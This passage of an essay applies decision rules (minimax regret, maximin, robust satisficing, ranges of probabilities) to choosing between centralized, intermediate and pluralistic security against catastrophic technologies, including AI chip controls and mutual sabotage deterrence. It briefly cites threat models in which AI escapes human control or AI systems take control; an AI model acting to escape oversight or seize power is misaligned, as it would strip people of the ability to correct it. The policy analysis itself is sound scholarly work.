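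These studies show that the measures can rank options differently, but how often they do so in one study wouldn't tell us how often they would for the security choice, because that depends on the options and scenarios. If one water plan is better than another in nearly every drought, almost any measure will rank it higher. Centralized and pluralistic security each do best where the other does worst, so the measures are much more likely to rank them differently, as they did on the security table.

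The agreement among regret measures suggests that someone who has decided to minimize regret needn't worry much about exactly how to measure it, but it gives no reason to prefer regret to the other measures.

### The Sumatran rhino

In at least one case, policymakers followed a rule's recommendation and the outcome is known. Sprenger (2012), in *Environmental Risk Analysis*, describes a 1987 analysis of whether to save the Sumatran rhino by moving the animals, creating a new reserve or breeding them in captivity. Experts estimated the probabilities of hazards such as poaching and disease, and captive breeding had the highest expected utility. Policymakers adopted it, with disastrous results.

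In 2005, Regan and colleagues reanalyzed the problem with info-gap theory. They found that captive breeding was best only if the estimates were nearly right. When they allowed for larger errors, a new reserve became the better choice.

This is weak evidence that a robust rule would have done better. It comes from a single decision, and a sound decision can still have a bad outcome. The researchers who reanalyzed the decision also already knew how captive breeding had turned out.

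A modest correction to the probabilities would not have changed the original choice either. In Regan and colleagues' simplified figures, captive breeding has an expected utility of 0.159, compared with 0.086 for each of the alternatives. Captive breeding does worse than the alternatives only against "demographic accidents", chance events that can wipe out a small population. In the experts' figures, these accidents had about 55% of the total weight. Expected utility would have favored a new reserve only if that share had been above about 85%, with the other hazards in the same proportions to one another.

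### What applies to the security choice

The scores and rankings from these studies don't transfer to the choice between centralized and pluralistic security, because they depend on models of lakes, climates and reservoirs. Those models are imperfect, but people can check at least parts of them. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, reports that researchers compared the climate component of DICE-2016, a widely used model of climate and the economy, with more comprehensive climate models and found it miscalibrated. A later version of DICE replaced it. Cai and colleagues had also found that running an earlier version of DICE in ten-year steps instead of one-year steps could raise the recommended carbon tax by up to about 50%. Errors like these could go unnoticed in a model of mature weapons and world government, because there is nothing comparable to check it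 against.

The options differ too. The town can choose any level of pollution, and a government can cut emissions by 40% or 45%, so a small error in the analysis usually leads to a slightly wrong policy. With only three security arrangements to choose from, a small error can change the choice from independent powers to a world authority.

The town also decides again every year, and it measures the threshold more accurately as the lake approaches it. A water utility will also face more than one drought. When the choice recurs, a rule that does well on average can make up for its bad years, but a civilization that chooses the wrong permanent arrangement may not be able to choose again. The climate study is closer to the security choice in this respect, because it fixes each path at the start and doesn't model learning.

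Only the results that follow from the arithmetic carry over to security. Maximin rejects a protection that requires sacrifices and might fail, whether against warming or weapons. The rules agree when one mistake is far worse than the other. For example, everyone who puts the chance of offense dominance at 10% or more would prefer centralized to pluralistic security on expected value only if centralizing gained at least nine times as much in the offense-dominant world as it lost in the other. In the security table, it gains only 1.25 times as much.

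## Whether an intermediate arrangement can work in both worlds

Minimax regret selects the intermediate arrangement from the payoff table, and several other rules select it under some settings. This result is useful only if a real institution could achieve the payoff of 40 that the table assigns to the arrangement in an offense-dominant world.

### What partial control has to achieve

Suppose partial control mostly fails when offense dominates, so that the arrangement is worth 15 instead of 40 in that world. Its largest regret is then 45, compared with 40 for centralized security, so centralized security is again the minimax-regret choice. The cutoff is still a score of 20 when offense dominates.

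Someone who maximizes expected value should require a higher score from the intermediate arrangement, because if it scores below about 29, at least one of the pure options does better at every probability of offense dominance.

These scores are easier to judge as probabilities. Suppose partial control either holds permanently or ends in destruction, which is worth 0. If it holds, people live as they would under the same arrangement in a defense-dominant world, which is worth 70. A score of 40 then corresponds to a 57% chance that control holds, a score of 29 to 41%, and a score of 20 to 29%.

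A 29% chance is harder to reach than it sounds, because control has to hold against every route to destruction. Nielsen calls methods that are simple, immensely destructive and nearly impossible to govern *recipes for ruin*. If one exists, a single person following it can be enough to cause destruction. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a national security plan for advanced AI, similarly says that a single case of AI escaping human control might be enough.

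If twelve technologies could each end civilization, and the controls on each had a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all twelve held would be 28%, which is just too low. Gaps in membership do more damage. In the small model's dangerous future, if the controls worked perfectly on 95% of the million capable actors and not at all on the rest, the chance of surviving a century would be 8%, compared with 61% if they covered 99%. Even a small uncovered share is dangerous because these weapons work in anyone's hands, whereas an alliance that disarmed 95% of its enemies' soldiers would have little left to fear.

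### Four candidates

The candidates differ in what they centralize, and therefore in how they fail.

| Candidate | What comes under central control | Who controls it | If offense dominates | If defense dominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of materials | A few scarce inputs to weapons | Inspectors under a treaty | Works only if every weapon needs a scarce input | Small costs to research and industry |
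| Shared authority with vetoes | Decisive force, or most advanced computing | Rival powers jointly | Often fails to act | Does little harm |
| Surveillance with guarantees | Detection of dangerous projects | Not yet specified | Works if it recognizes the danger and somebody can respond | Does well if the guarantees hold |
| Nonproliferation with deterrence | Access to dangerous AI | Each major power, with rivals able to sabotage it | Works while dangerous projects are few and visible | Deterrence weakens, but matters less |

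### Controlling a few materials

Nuclear weapons show why this approach can work. The obstacle to building one is getting the material, which governments control under the nuclear nonproliferation treaty. Nielsen recounts how the weapons designer Ted Taylor told the writer John McPhee that a crude bomb would be alarmingly simple to make for anyone who had the plutonium. A physicist, Peter Zimmerman, later worked out such a design. Nielsen also calculates that the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 if bought as electricity.

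The treaty is an intermediate arrangement because it leaves each state its own army, laws and laboratories. In a defense-dominant world, it would burden states little. In an offense-dominant world, whether it works depends on whether each weapon requires a scarce material that can be controlled, like plutonium. Bostrom's imaginary bomb, made from a battery, metal and glass, requires no such material.

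The nuclear record also makes the method look better than it is. Four states have nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the world has survived this partly because others can deter them. The same amount of proliferation would be fatal with a weapon that a single undeterrable group could use.

Advanced computer chips are the most discussed AI equivalent of plutonium. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes a future called "The Wild Frontier" in which chip controls fail. Other manufacturers learn to make the chips, somebody steals or publishes the trained models, or training costs less than expected. A trained model is mostly software, so its owner can't recall stolen or published copies.

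A list of materials could therefore score 40 points or more while bottlenecks last, but little more than pluralistic security's 10 afterwards. Maturity is a bad time to rely on bottlenecks, because people will have had the most time to find ways around them.

### An authority that rivals share

Rival powers could jointly control the decisive force instead of trusting one ruler with it, and each member could veto its use. The permanent members of the United Nations Security Council already have such a veto. The veto protects against capture, but it also lets any one member block action against a dangerous project that it wants to continue.

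The voting rule determines the balance between these two risks. Suppose there are five powers. Each supports a necessary intervention with a probability of 90%, and each would support turning the authority against the world's people with a probability of 25%, the chance of capture implied by the payoff table. If they decide independently, the results are:

| Votes needed | Acts against one threat | Acts against all of ten threats | Agrees to misuse |
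|---|---|---|---|
| A single ruler decides | 90% | 35% | 25% |
| 3 of 5 | 99% | 92% | 10% |
| 4 of 5 | 92% | 43% | 2% |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Full vetoes nearly eliminate misuse, but the authority almost never gets through ten threats. A four-fifths rule beats the single ruler on every measure. If sharing power works, it is more likely to work through a large majority than through vetoes.

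The assumption of independence is optimistic, though, because three powers could agree to rule the other two, and allies might protect one another's projects. Voting rules also can't solve the problem of the members' own weapons. If the members keep enough weapons to resist the authority, any of them could start the catastrophe it exists to prevent. If they give those weapons up, the result is centralized security with five rulers instead of one.

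*AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* proposes a less complete version. An international organization would hold most of the world's most advanced computing power in a few secure facilities and coordinate AI development there. At first, it would make decisions in the way the European Coal and Steel Community did, whose High Authority could bind member governments by majority vote. The powers would keep deterrence as a second safeguard. This arrangement might contain AI while it needs enormous data centers, but a pathogen made in an ordinary laboratory would need separate controls.

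Getting rivals to join may be the largest obstacle. Pavel and colleagues interviewed 26 people about AI and geopolitics. Some wanted an international laboratory modeled on CERN, the European particle physics organization. Others doubted it could succeed and preferred leadership by the United States and trusted partners. In "The Corked Bottle", another future that Pavel and colleagues describe, an accident frightens governments into a treaty with international monitoring of data centers. Verification is patchy, and the United States and China continue their work in secret. A shared authority with monitoring that weak would probably score below 20 if offense dominated.

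One could also reverse the veto, so that any member could halt a project instead of blocking action against it. With the same 90% figure, all five would overlook a real danger only once in 100,000 cases. But if each had a 25% chance of wanting to halt a given harmless project, at least one would do so 76% of the time. The arrangement would be much safer in the offense-dominant world but would suppress much useful technology in the other.

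### Surveillance with guarantees

Nielsen suggests looking for "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect and suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as those people have today. It would protect many kinds of privacy and leave people free to develop most science and technology. By "provably" he means very strong guarantees, including mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards where they aren't.

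He has not worked out a design, but he sees room for improvement because existing surveillance agencies usually have little outside oversight, rarely divide their work among parties with different motives, and often face no effective competition. Apple holds far more information about him than the East German secret police held about most citizens, yet he is struck by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the US National Security Agency seem to have done with the information they have.

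The comparison with Apple is only partly reassuring. Nielsen notes that Apple doesn't have the power of life and death over its customers. Apple also has competitors and answers to courts it doesn't control. Nielsen considers surveillance more naturally a monopoly than computing, which makes surveillance more practical as a protection and more dangerous if somebody captures it.

A system that revealed only dangerous activity would be hard to build, and Nielsen promises less than that. Suppose 8,000 people in a world of eight billion start projects that could destroy civilization, and the system detects all of them. If it also flags one harmless person in 10,000, it will expose 800,000 innocent people, who will make up 99% of everyone it flags. The false alarm rate would have to fall to one in a million before even half of those flagged were dangerous.

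Unknown dangers make this harder, because a system can keep harmless activity private only if its designers know what dangerous activity looks like. On Nielsen's imaginary planet of magnesium sand, a system that searched for weapons and pathogens would miss a chemist making oxygen. A system that monitored everything might detect the danger in time, but it would lose the privacy that distinguishes Nielsen's proposal from Bostrom's freedom tags.

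As with the freedom tags, detection alone wouldn't stop a government that ran a dangerous project. Other powers would still need enough force to intervene or a threat the government took seriously.

If such a system worked and somebody could enforce its findings, it might score 65 in the offense-dominant world and 75 in the defense-dominant one. It would then beat ordinary centralized security in both worlds, so no rule that respects dominance would choose centralized security. This makes the research attractive, but describing the system's benefits doesn't make it an available option.

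### Nonproliferation and mutual sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang try to get protection without a common authority. They reject lifting all restraints on AI, relying on a voluntary halt, and racing for a monopoly. Their alternative uses deterrence against states and nonproliferation against terrorists and other rogue actors.

The deterrence is called *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM. If one state tries to gain dominance through superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), its rivals sabotage the project. They might start with covert cyberattacks and could ultimately strike its data centers. Since each state expects this response, it should be deterred from trying. Each state has something like the reversed veto, but enforces it alone.

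Nonproliferation keeps dangerous AI capabilities away from people whom nobody can deter. *Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes restricting technologies that favor attackers and sharing those that favor defenders more freely. This has an advantage over choosing one arrangement for everything, because a civilization could restrict pathogens and share vaccines without knowing whether technology favors attackers or defenders overall. But it would have to judge each technology correctly before releasing it.

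In an offense-dominant world, MAIM works only if dangerous projects are few, visible and easy to sabotage. Those conditions are plausible for AI that depends on huge data centers. But if a small group can eventually build the same system in a basement, there is no obvious target to strike, and nonproliferation has to prevent every catastrophe by itself.

Deterrence is weaker if defense dominates, because rivals may be unable to sabotage a well-protected data center. This matters less if they can also protect themselves from whatever it produces. The worst case is a mixed balance, in which data centers are easy to defend but people are not, because nobody could then stop a project that might kill everyone.

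The threats themselves carry risk. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* responds that the tensions come from building superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. That may be right for the present rivalry, where the alternative is also dangerous, but a permanent arrangement has to meet a harsher standard because its risk accumulates. Suppose deterrence starts with a score of 40 in the offense-dominant world, and each crisis has a 1% chance of causing a war that destroys everything. After 69 crises, the expected score falls below 20, and centralized security becomes the minimax-regret choice.

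MAIM could therefore work well for getting through a dangerous transition and still be a poor choice for a mature civilization. None of the four candidates reliably stays above 20 in every kind of offense-dominant world. The closest is controlling materials if weapons have bottlenecks, or a shared authority if rivals will accept decisions they oppose.

### What "no-regret" means

If no arrangement is safe in both worlds, planners might look for smaller measures that help in either. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) sets out six archetypal strategies for the United States, then proposes several "no-regret steps" as the first foundations of a national strategy.

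Taken literally, the phrase sets a very high standard. If a measure costs *c* and brings a benefit *b* in a given state of the world, the regret from adopting it is *c* − *b* when the cost is larger, and zero otherwise. The measure has zero regret only if:

*b* ≥ *c* in every state

A measure with a small downside can be worth adopting without meeting this condition. If its downside is 1 point in every world and it has no benefit in one of them, its regret there is 1. Minimax regret would still select it if its benefit in another world, before subtracting the downside, were more than 2 points, because not adopting it would then cause the larger regret.

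A step that fits all six national strategies may still cause regret. Strategies are options, and regret depends on an option's results in different states of the world. All six strategies could share a false assumption.

### Sixteen futures for AI

Pavel and colleagues and the former US national security adviser Jake Sullivan, writing with Tal Feldman, each describe eight futures in which one could test such measures. The eight in Pavel and colleagues' RAND study depend on who develops *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that can perform any intellectual task a person can, and on who gains from it:

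| Result | Many developers | One leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains | A coalition of democracies leads | The US government controls AI directly |
| Its rivals gain | A new cold war with China | China leads |
| Both lose power | AGI spreads almost everywhere | AI systems take control |
| Development stops | A treaty follows an accident | The rivalry threatens war |

Only two of the descriptions specify the offense-defense balance. In the future led by democracies, AGI favors neither attack nor defense, and wide use helps society protect itself. In the future with direct government control, AI favors offense, partly because it finds software flaws better than it fixes them, so the government decides against letting it spread. This pairing agrees with the payoff table, but it is an assumption of the scenarios, not independent evidence for the table.

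These futures can't serve directly as columns in a regret calculation. Pavel and colleagues treat centralization as partly a result of policy, including export controls, so each future mixes what decision makers choose with what they can't control. They also selected the futures for impact rather than likelihood. And they judged them by their effects on American power, but a future that is good for the United States could still be bad for most of the world.

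*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, *Foreign Affairs*, 2026) builds its eight worlds from three questions: whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off, whether rivals will be able to copy breakthroughs easily, and whether China is racing to lead the field or planning to imitate. This comes closer to a list of states of nature, although American policy can influence at least the last two answers. None of the questions covers whether mature AI favors attackers, so a measure could succeed in all eight worlds and still fail in an offense-dominant one.

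### Measures said to help in every future

Under Sullivan and Feldman's scheme, export controls on chips do not work in both worlds. If superintelligence is possible and hard to copy, and China is racing for it, they would tighten the controls as far as the government could enforce them. If AI levels off and breakthroughs are easy to copy, but China is still racing, the controls bring less benefit and might hinder the spread of American systems.

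Pavel and colleagues recommend investing in American leadership in AI and building alliances around shared rules. Both measures help in several of the favorable futures they describe. But in the future that ends in the threat of war, China fears a growing American lead and resents being denied advanced chips. The investment could have very large regret in that future, even if it cost a modest amount.

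They also suggest that any future may require work on safety and *alignment*, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. This work comes closer to zero regret, since nobody benefits from an AI that its owners can't control. But in the future where China leads, AI gives autocrats loyal service and truthful advice that their subordinates might withhold. Reliable AI could make a captured central authority more durable, so alignment work would carry some regret in worlds where that happens. It still seems well worth doing, because without it AI systems might take power themselves.

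Resilience is a stronger candidate than most for an arrangement that works in both worlds. Jackson's RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), argues that countries should aim for the largest benefit from AI after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that adopts AI later but recovers better from such harm could overtake one that adopted it first. Jackson tests the argument on four futures between abundance and cataclysm, and finds that resilience matters more as incidents grow more severe and spread more easily.

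Backup power, spare hospital capacity and civil defense are valuable when most people survive. They may add nothing against a weapon that kills everyone, but the regret from spending money on them would be small. The regret could also be small in a world so safe that nobody ever needed them. Resilience is therefore cheap insurance against the large range of disasters between these two extremes.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, build a national strategy around this idea. They want the United States to make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient, develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, and preserve as many long-term options as possible. The strategy does not try to win the race to AGI or slow it down. Rideout is a form of pluralistic security with stronger defenses, since no shared body controls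 anything.

The arrangement's two main components need separate tests. Protecting data centers against sabotage has low regret in most worlds, although it could weaken MAIM by removing the threat of sabotage that deters a bid for dominance. Countering a rival's weapons is riskier, because a system that can disable them after an attack may also be able to disable them before one, and the rival can't be sure which use the owner intends.

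In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) regard a stable global security architecture as a prerequisite for realizing AI's benefits. People who accept this still have to choose the architecture, since one could argue that either a world authority or a balance among independent powers would provide stability.

Resilience can affect the choice of arrangement only if it helps some arrangements more than others. Measures that help all of them equally leave every regret unchanged, as cheap energy did. Suppose partial control is worth 15 in the offense-dominant world, and resilience adds 6 points there to the intermediate and pluralistic arrangements but none to centralized security, which already stops most attacks. The intermediate arrangement's largest regret then falls from 45 to 39, and minimax regret favors it over centralized security by one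 point.

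## Whether the choice should be made without probabilities

In the resilience example, a single point decided the minimax-regret choice, and the rule did not require an estimate of how likely an offense-dominant world is. A *Bayesian*, who states uncertain beliefs as probabilities and revises them as evidence arrives, would start by making that estimate.

### The Bayesian case

Anyone who picks an arrangement acts as if they had a probability in mind. Between the two pure options, the break-even probability of offense dominance is about 0.44, so a person who centralizes acts like an expected-value maximizer who puts the probability above that. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes the economist Milton Friedman's general claim that we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event".

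Phillips-Robins (2022) applies the argument to policymakers in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, an essay for the Institute for Law & AI. People may say they can't put a probability on a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow, but they still ride it to work. Although policymakers can turn down a bet, they can't avoid choosing a policy, because doing nothing is also a policy.

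Maximin shows why a Bayesian would want the probability of offense dominance stated explicitly. On the original table, maximin selects centralized over pluralistic security, a choice that a Bayesian would make only if that probability were above 0.44. Maximin also selects centralized security in the earlier case where the authority was nearly powerless and the two options scored 6 and 1 if offense dominated, but there the probability would have to be above 40/45, or 0.89. The evidence about weapons is the same in both cases. Someone who believed the probability was 0.6 and followed maximin would be acting against that belief in the second case, perhaps without noticing.

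Bayesians also have a betting argument, known as the *Dutch book*. Suppose a man would pay $60 for a ticket worth $100 if offense dominates, and $50 for a ticket worth $100 if defense does. A bookmaker who sells him both collects $110 and pays out $100 whichever dominates. The man avoids a certain loss only if his two prices add up to no more than $100. If he is also willing to sell tickets at those prices, they must add up to exactly $100, just as probabilities add up to 1.

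This argument is weaker for a choice a civilization makes only once, since a guaranteed loss requires at least two bets. But many smaller decisions depend on the same unknown. A civilization that assumed offense would win when it set up its inspectors, and assumed defense would win when it planned its vaccines, could waste a great deal on both.

*Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, a chapter on decision theory for economists, describes a related result about *admissible* decision rules, those for which no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in some. Under certain conditions, every admissible rule is the best one for some set of probabilities. No probabilities justify the weaker intermediate arrangement considered earlier, which scores 30 and 65 in the two worlds. A lottery with a 45% chance of centralized security and a 55% chance of pluralistic security does better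 in both, with expected scores of 32.5 and 67.

The theorem doesn't determine which probabilities to use. In one of the chapter's examples, a decision maker must determine which of two models produced some data. If she correctly identifies the first model 90% of the time, her behavior fits a prior probability of 0.68 for that model, provided that both kinds of success are equally valuable. If success with the second model is worth half as much, the same behavior fits a prior of 0.51. Observers therefore can't infer people's beliefs from their choices without also knowing their values, which is a good reason to state both beliefs and values.

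### Whether a precise number would be arbitrary

The philosopher John Broome accepts that the evidence about climate change doesn't determine every probability. His advice is to keep using expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values". Mogensen and Thorstad quote this advice and reply that the best policy under one person's best guess at the probabilities may be catastrophic under others that fit the evidence equally well.

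Two careful people might estimate the probability of offense dominance at 0.4 and 0.5, and neither could show that the other was wrong. Yet with only the pure options available, the first should choose pluralistic security and the second centralized security. If pluralistic security were chosen and 0.7 would have been a better estimate, its expected score would be 23 points below that of centralized security.

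Sunstein thinks Friedman's argument shows only that an observer can infer probabilities from behavior. One could infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but this doesn't mean that the dogs never face real uncertainty. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Jon Elster, a political scientist could produce a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would think of acting on it. The mature balance is much more like Norway in 3000 than like house fires. Sunstein also rejects treating every possibility as equally likely, which he calls essentially arbitrary.

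Phillips-Robins discusses the same Norwegian example and reaches the opposite conclusion, arguing that since people can't avoid relying on probabilities, they should try to estimate them better. Psychological biases distort such estimates, but they also distort cautious rules of thumb, and policymakers have time to correct for them.

Both have a point. The probability is a guess, but the choice depends on it even if nobody states it. How much this matters depends on how precise the guess has to be. Sunstein describes *bounded uncertainty*, in which people know only that a quantity lies within certain limits. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should go ahead without working out the probabilities in between. Likewise, if everyone agreed that the probability of offense dominance was at least 0.6, centralized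 security would have the highest expected score whatever the exact figure. Limits alone don't settle the choice when the range includes 1/3 or 5/9, because the best of the three arrangements changes at those probabilities.

### Robust satisficing and hidden probabilities

Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether robust satisficing can do without a precise number. One version of the rule counts the states of the world in which an option's outcome is good enough. Another counts how many of the *probability assignments* the evidence allows would make the option's expected value good enough. In either version, "good enough" can mean a fixed score or a small enough regret.

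The case for counting starts from a picture that philosophers use for imprecise beliefs. They imagine a committee on which each member holds one of the probability assignments that the evidence allows. Suppose the members' probabilities of offense dominance are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7. Several existing rules then give a few members too much power:

- The "Liberal" rule permits any option that at least one member ranks first. It permits all three arrangements.
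- The "Conservative" rule permits only options that every member ranks first. It permits none.
- Rules that look only at an option's lowest expected value, or at its lowest and highest, ignore everyone between the extremes.

Under robust satisficing, the moderate members' views affect the choice. At a threshold of 52, the intermediate arrangement is good enough for 75% of the committee, centralized security for 58%, and pluralistic security for 35%.

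But counting committee members requires weighting them, and the weights look much like probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad recall Savage's objection that anyone who assigns probabilities to probabilities has thereby settled on a single probability, the average. If the committee is evenly spread, the average is 0.5. The expected scores at 0.5 are 52.5 for centralized security, 55 for the intermediate arrangement and 47.5 for pluralistic security, so one could have chosen the intermediate arrangement without consulting a committee.

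The weights may not be probabilities, since that would require exactly one member of the committee to be right. Some philosophers, such as James Joyce, hold that when evidence is incomplete, the right opinion is itself imprecise. On that view, no single member is right, so the weights don't measure anyone's chance of being right.

Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure how many people this reply will persuade. They point out that advocates of robust methods often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that correct ones exist. The version that counts states can't use the reply at all. Even where it works, someone still has to justify the weights. For example, if two-thirds of the committee held probabilities above 0.6, the intermediate arrangement would be good enough for at most a third of the members at a threshold of 52, and centralized security would win.

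### Why settle for good enough

All the options are already known, so satisficing saves no search time. One could instead choose the option that is *best* under the most probability assignments, as Starr proposed.

Mogensen and Thorstad defend robust satisficing by comparing it and Starr's rule to voting systems. Starr's rule resembles plurality voting, in which each committee member votes for one favorite, while robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which each member votes for every option that is good enough. A well-known weakness of plurality voting is that similar candidates split the vote.

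Suppose the committee covers every probability from 0 to 1. Then 44% of members rank centralized security first, 33% pluralistic security and 22% the intermediate arrangement. If somebody split centralized security into two nearly identical versions, each might get 22%, and pluralistic security would win. Under approval voting with a threshold of 55, members who approved of centralized security would approve of both versions, so the intermediate arrangement would still win with 50%. Mogensen and Thorstad consider this important because people can divide any policy into as many versions as they like.

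The protection requires a fixed threshold. If "good enough" means having a small regret, a new option can raise the standard and change which of the others pass, much as adding ungoverned pluralism changed the minimax-regret choice. They therefore reject the regret-based threshold that is standard in RDM. They add that a catastrophe is bad in itself, not only in comparison with what people could have had. If runaway warming made the Earth uninhabitable and no policy could have prevented it, no policy would have any regret, but the result would still be a catastrophe.

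They also acknowledge that some voting methods need no threshold and might be better than either of these, which they see as the strongest obstacle to their defense. One such method compares the options in pairs. With the committee spread from 0 to 1, the intermediate arrangement beats pluralistic security with 67% of the vote and centralized security with 56%, although only 22% of members rank it first.

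With only two worlds, however, pairwise voting always picks the option with the highest expected value when each world is given an even chance, as minimax regret does when there are two options. An option that beats a rival for the middle member, at 0.5, also beats it for every member on one side of the middle, and so has a majority.

### Heuristics for institutions

The Bayesian objection assumes that a decision rule is supposed to define the right choice. David Thorstad's *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* argues that methods such as RDM and info-gap theory are instead *heuristics*, practical procedures for reaching good decisions. They suit institutions, which can supply the computing power, expertise and many participants that these methods need.

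These methods leave out a lot, which suggests that they are shortcuts for making decisions rather than definitions of the right choice. Info-gap theory, for example, ignores how badly an option would fail, which is a common kind of omission in a shortcut but would be strange in a definition. The methods also give detailed advice on building models and searching for new options, which a definition would not need because it would only have to rank the options.

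Thorstad gives the example of the Thames Estuary 2100 project, which had to plan London's flood defenses for a century. The planners risked leaving historic areas exposed if they built the walls too low and wasting billions of pounds if they built them too high. Climate models couldn't reliably predict local conditions that far ahead, so the planners supplemented traditional analysis with methods for deep uncertainty.

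Thorstad argues that calculating expected utility isn't always the best way to maximize it. People who act out of love for their families may do more good than people who work out the expected utility of each kindness. An institution might likewise get better results on average from a heuristic. A Bayesian model detailed enough to compete would be enormously expensive, and most reputable consultants would often refuse to build one. Extra detail can also make predictions worse when there is little data to fit.

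*How to think about an uncertain future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly distinguishes expected value as an aim from expected-value calculations as a tool. According to the post, risk managers in finance largely stopped estimating likelihoods after the 2008 crisis. They now compare the size of each risk with the firm's vulnerability to it, and describe the worst case with and without protective measures.

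If Thorstad is right, a person can believe that the best arrangement is the one with the highest expected value and still use RDM to look for it. Failing one of Milnor's requirements also matters less, since a heuristic only has to work well. But its defenders then need evidence that it does, and Mogensen and Thorstad observe that nobody has yet seen the long-run results of decisions made this way. A permanent security arrangement may never provide a record to learn from, and anyone who judges the heuristic by expected value will need probabilities to do it. The argument therefore supports using RDM to find weaknesses and improve the options much more than using a robust rule to make the final choice.

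### A range of probabilities

People who can't defend a single number may still be able to defend a range. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* describes an approach that goes back to the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. One calculates each option's expected value at every probability in the range, then chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. On the original payoff table, the lowest expected scores are:

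| Probability of offense dominance | Centralized | Intermediate | Pluralistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 52.5 | **55** | 47.5 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 49.5 | **52** | 40 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | **49.5** | 49 | 32.5 |
| 0 to 1 | **45** | 40 | 10 |

With a range of zero width, the rule maximizes expected value. With the widest possible range, it becomes maximin.

Raising the upper bound from 0.6 to 0.7 changes the choice from the intermediate arrangement to centralized security. If the range runs from *l* to *u*, the intermediate arrangement beats centralized security when:

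70 − 30*u* > 45 + 15*l*, or 2*u* + *l* < 5/3

When *l* is 0.3, the choice switches at an upper bound of about 0.68. People who can't agree on a probability are unlikely to agree on whether its upper bound is 0.65 or 0.70. They might at least agree that it is above 1/3, which rules out pluralistic security under this rule.

The rule also evaluates each option using a different probability. With a range of 0.3 to 0.7, it uses 0.3 for centralized security and 0.7 for the intermediate arrangement. Centralized security then scores half a point higher, even though the intermediate arrangement has the higher expected score across 64% of the range. Mogensen and Thorstad object to this excessive influence of the extreme probabilities in the range.

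A softer version has no sharp boundaries. It starts from a baseline probability and still looks for the worst case, but adds a penalty that grows as the probability moves away from the baseline:

value = the minimum over *p* of [ expected score at *p* + ξ × (distance of *p* from the baseline) ]

A large ξ keeps the worst case close to the baseline, and a small one brings the rule close to maximin. If the baseline is 0.5 and distance is measured by relative entropy, the most common choice, the intermediate arrangement beats centralized security by 52.8 to 51.9 when ξ is 50 but loses by 49.8 to 51.1 when ξ is 20. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* notes that the axioms behind this approach don't determine the form of the penalty. People who disagreed about the upper bound would have to agree on ξ instead, which is even harder to interpret.

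### When more information makes the choice worse

Rules based on ranges can also lead people to abandon their own plans, a problem called *dynamic inconsistency*, and to refuse free information.

Suppose a civilization begins with a probability of exactly 0.5 that offense will dominate. It prefers the intermediate arrangement, which has an expected score of 55. A research institute then offers it a free report that predicts whether offense or defense will dominate. In either world, the chance that the prediction is correct is between 0.3 and 0.7, and nobody can narrow that range.

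If the report predicts offense, the probability of offense dominance becomes the chance that the report is correct, which ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. If the report predicts defense, the probability becomes one minus that chance, which has the same range. In both cases, the rule now selects centralized security.

Before reading the report, the civilization gives centralized security an expected score of only 52.5. Its best plan is to adopt the intermediate arrangement whatever the report predicts, but it will abandon that plan as soon as it reads the report. If it foresees this, it will refuse to read the report, even if refusing lowers its score by as much as 2.5 points.

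A Bayesian who thought the report was as likely to be right as wrong would ignore it after reading it and keep the 55 points. Free information cannot lower the expected value of a choice for someone with a single probability, because they can always ignore it.

The civilization could avoid the loss by binding itself to its plan in advance, but it is hard to bind later generations. The loss in this example is small, but the larger worry is that the rule can discourage people from reading research of uncertain reliability. Most research on mature weapons will be of that kind, so the rule is a poor fit for a problem people know so little about.

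### Precaution as a separate reason

Someone might want to avoid the worst case on moral grounds, whatever a rational person should believe about probabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes several arguments of this kind about climate change. McKinnon argues that people shouldn't impose conditions on future generations that they couldn't accept themselves. Caney argues that a serious threat to human rights justifies strict precautions, partly because the precautions needn't violate anyone's rights. Constant surveillance by a world authority might well violate rights, so Caney's argument doesn't easily extend to centralized security.

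The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends maximin as a form of precaution, but only under four conditions, which he adapts from John Rawls:

- people can't estimate the probabilities, or their estimates are extremely unreliable
- they care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees
- the options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes
- the threats are realistic

Sunstein quotes an illustration from Gardiner in which option A leads either to $100 or to being shot, and option B leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the probabilities, B is the sensible choice, because an extra $50 isn't worth the possibility of being shot.

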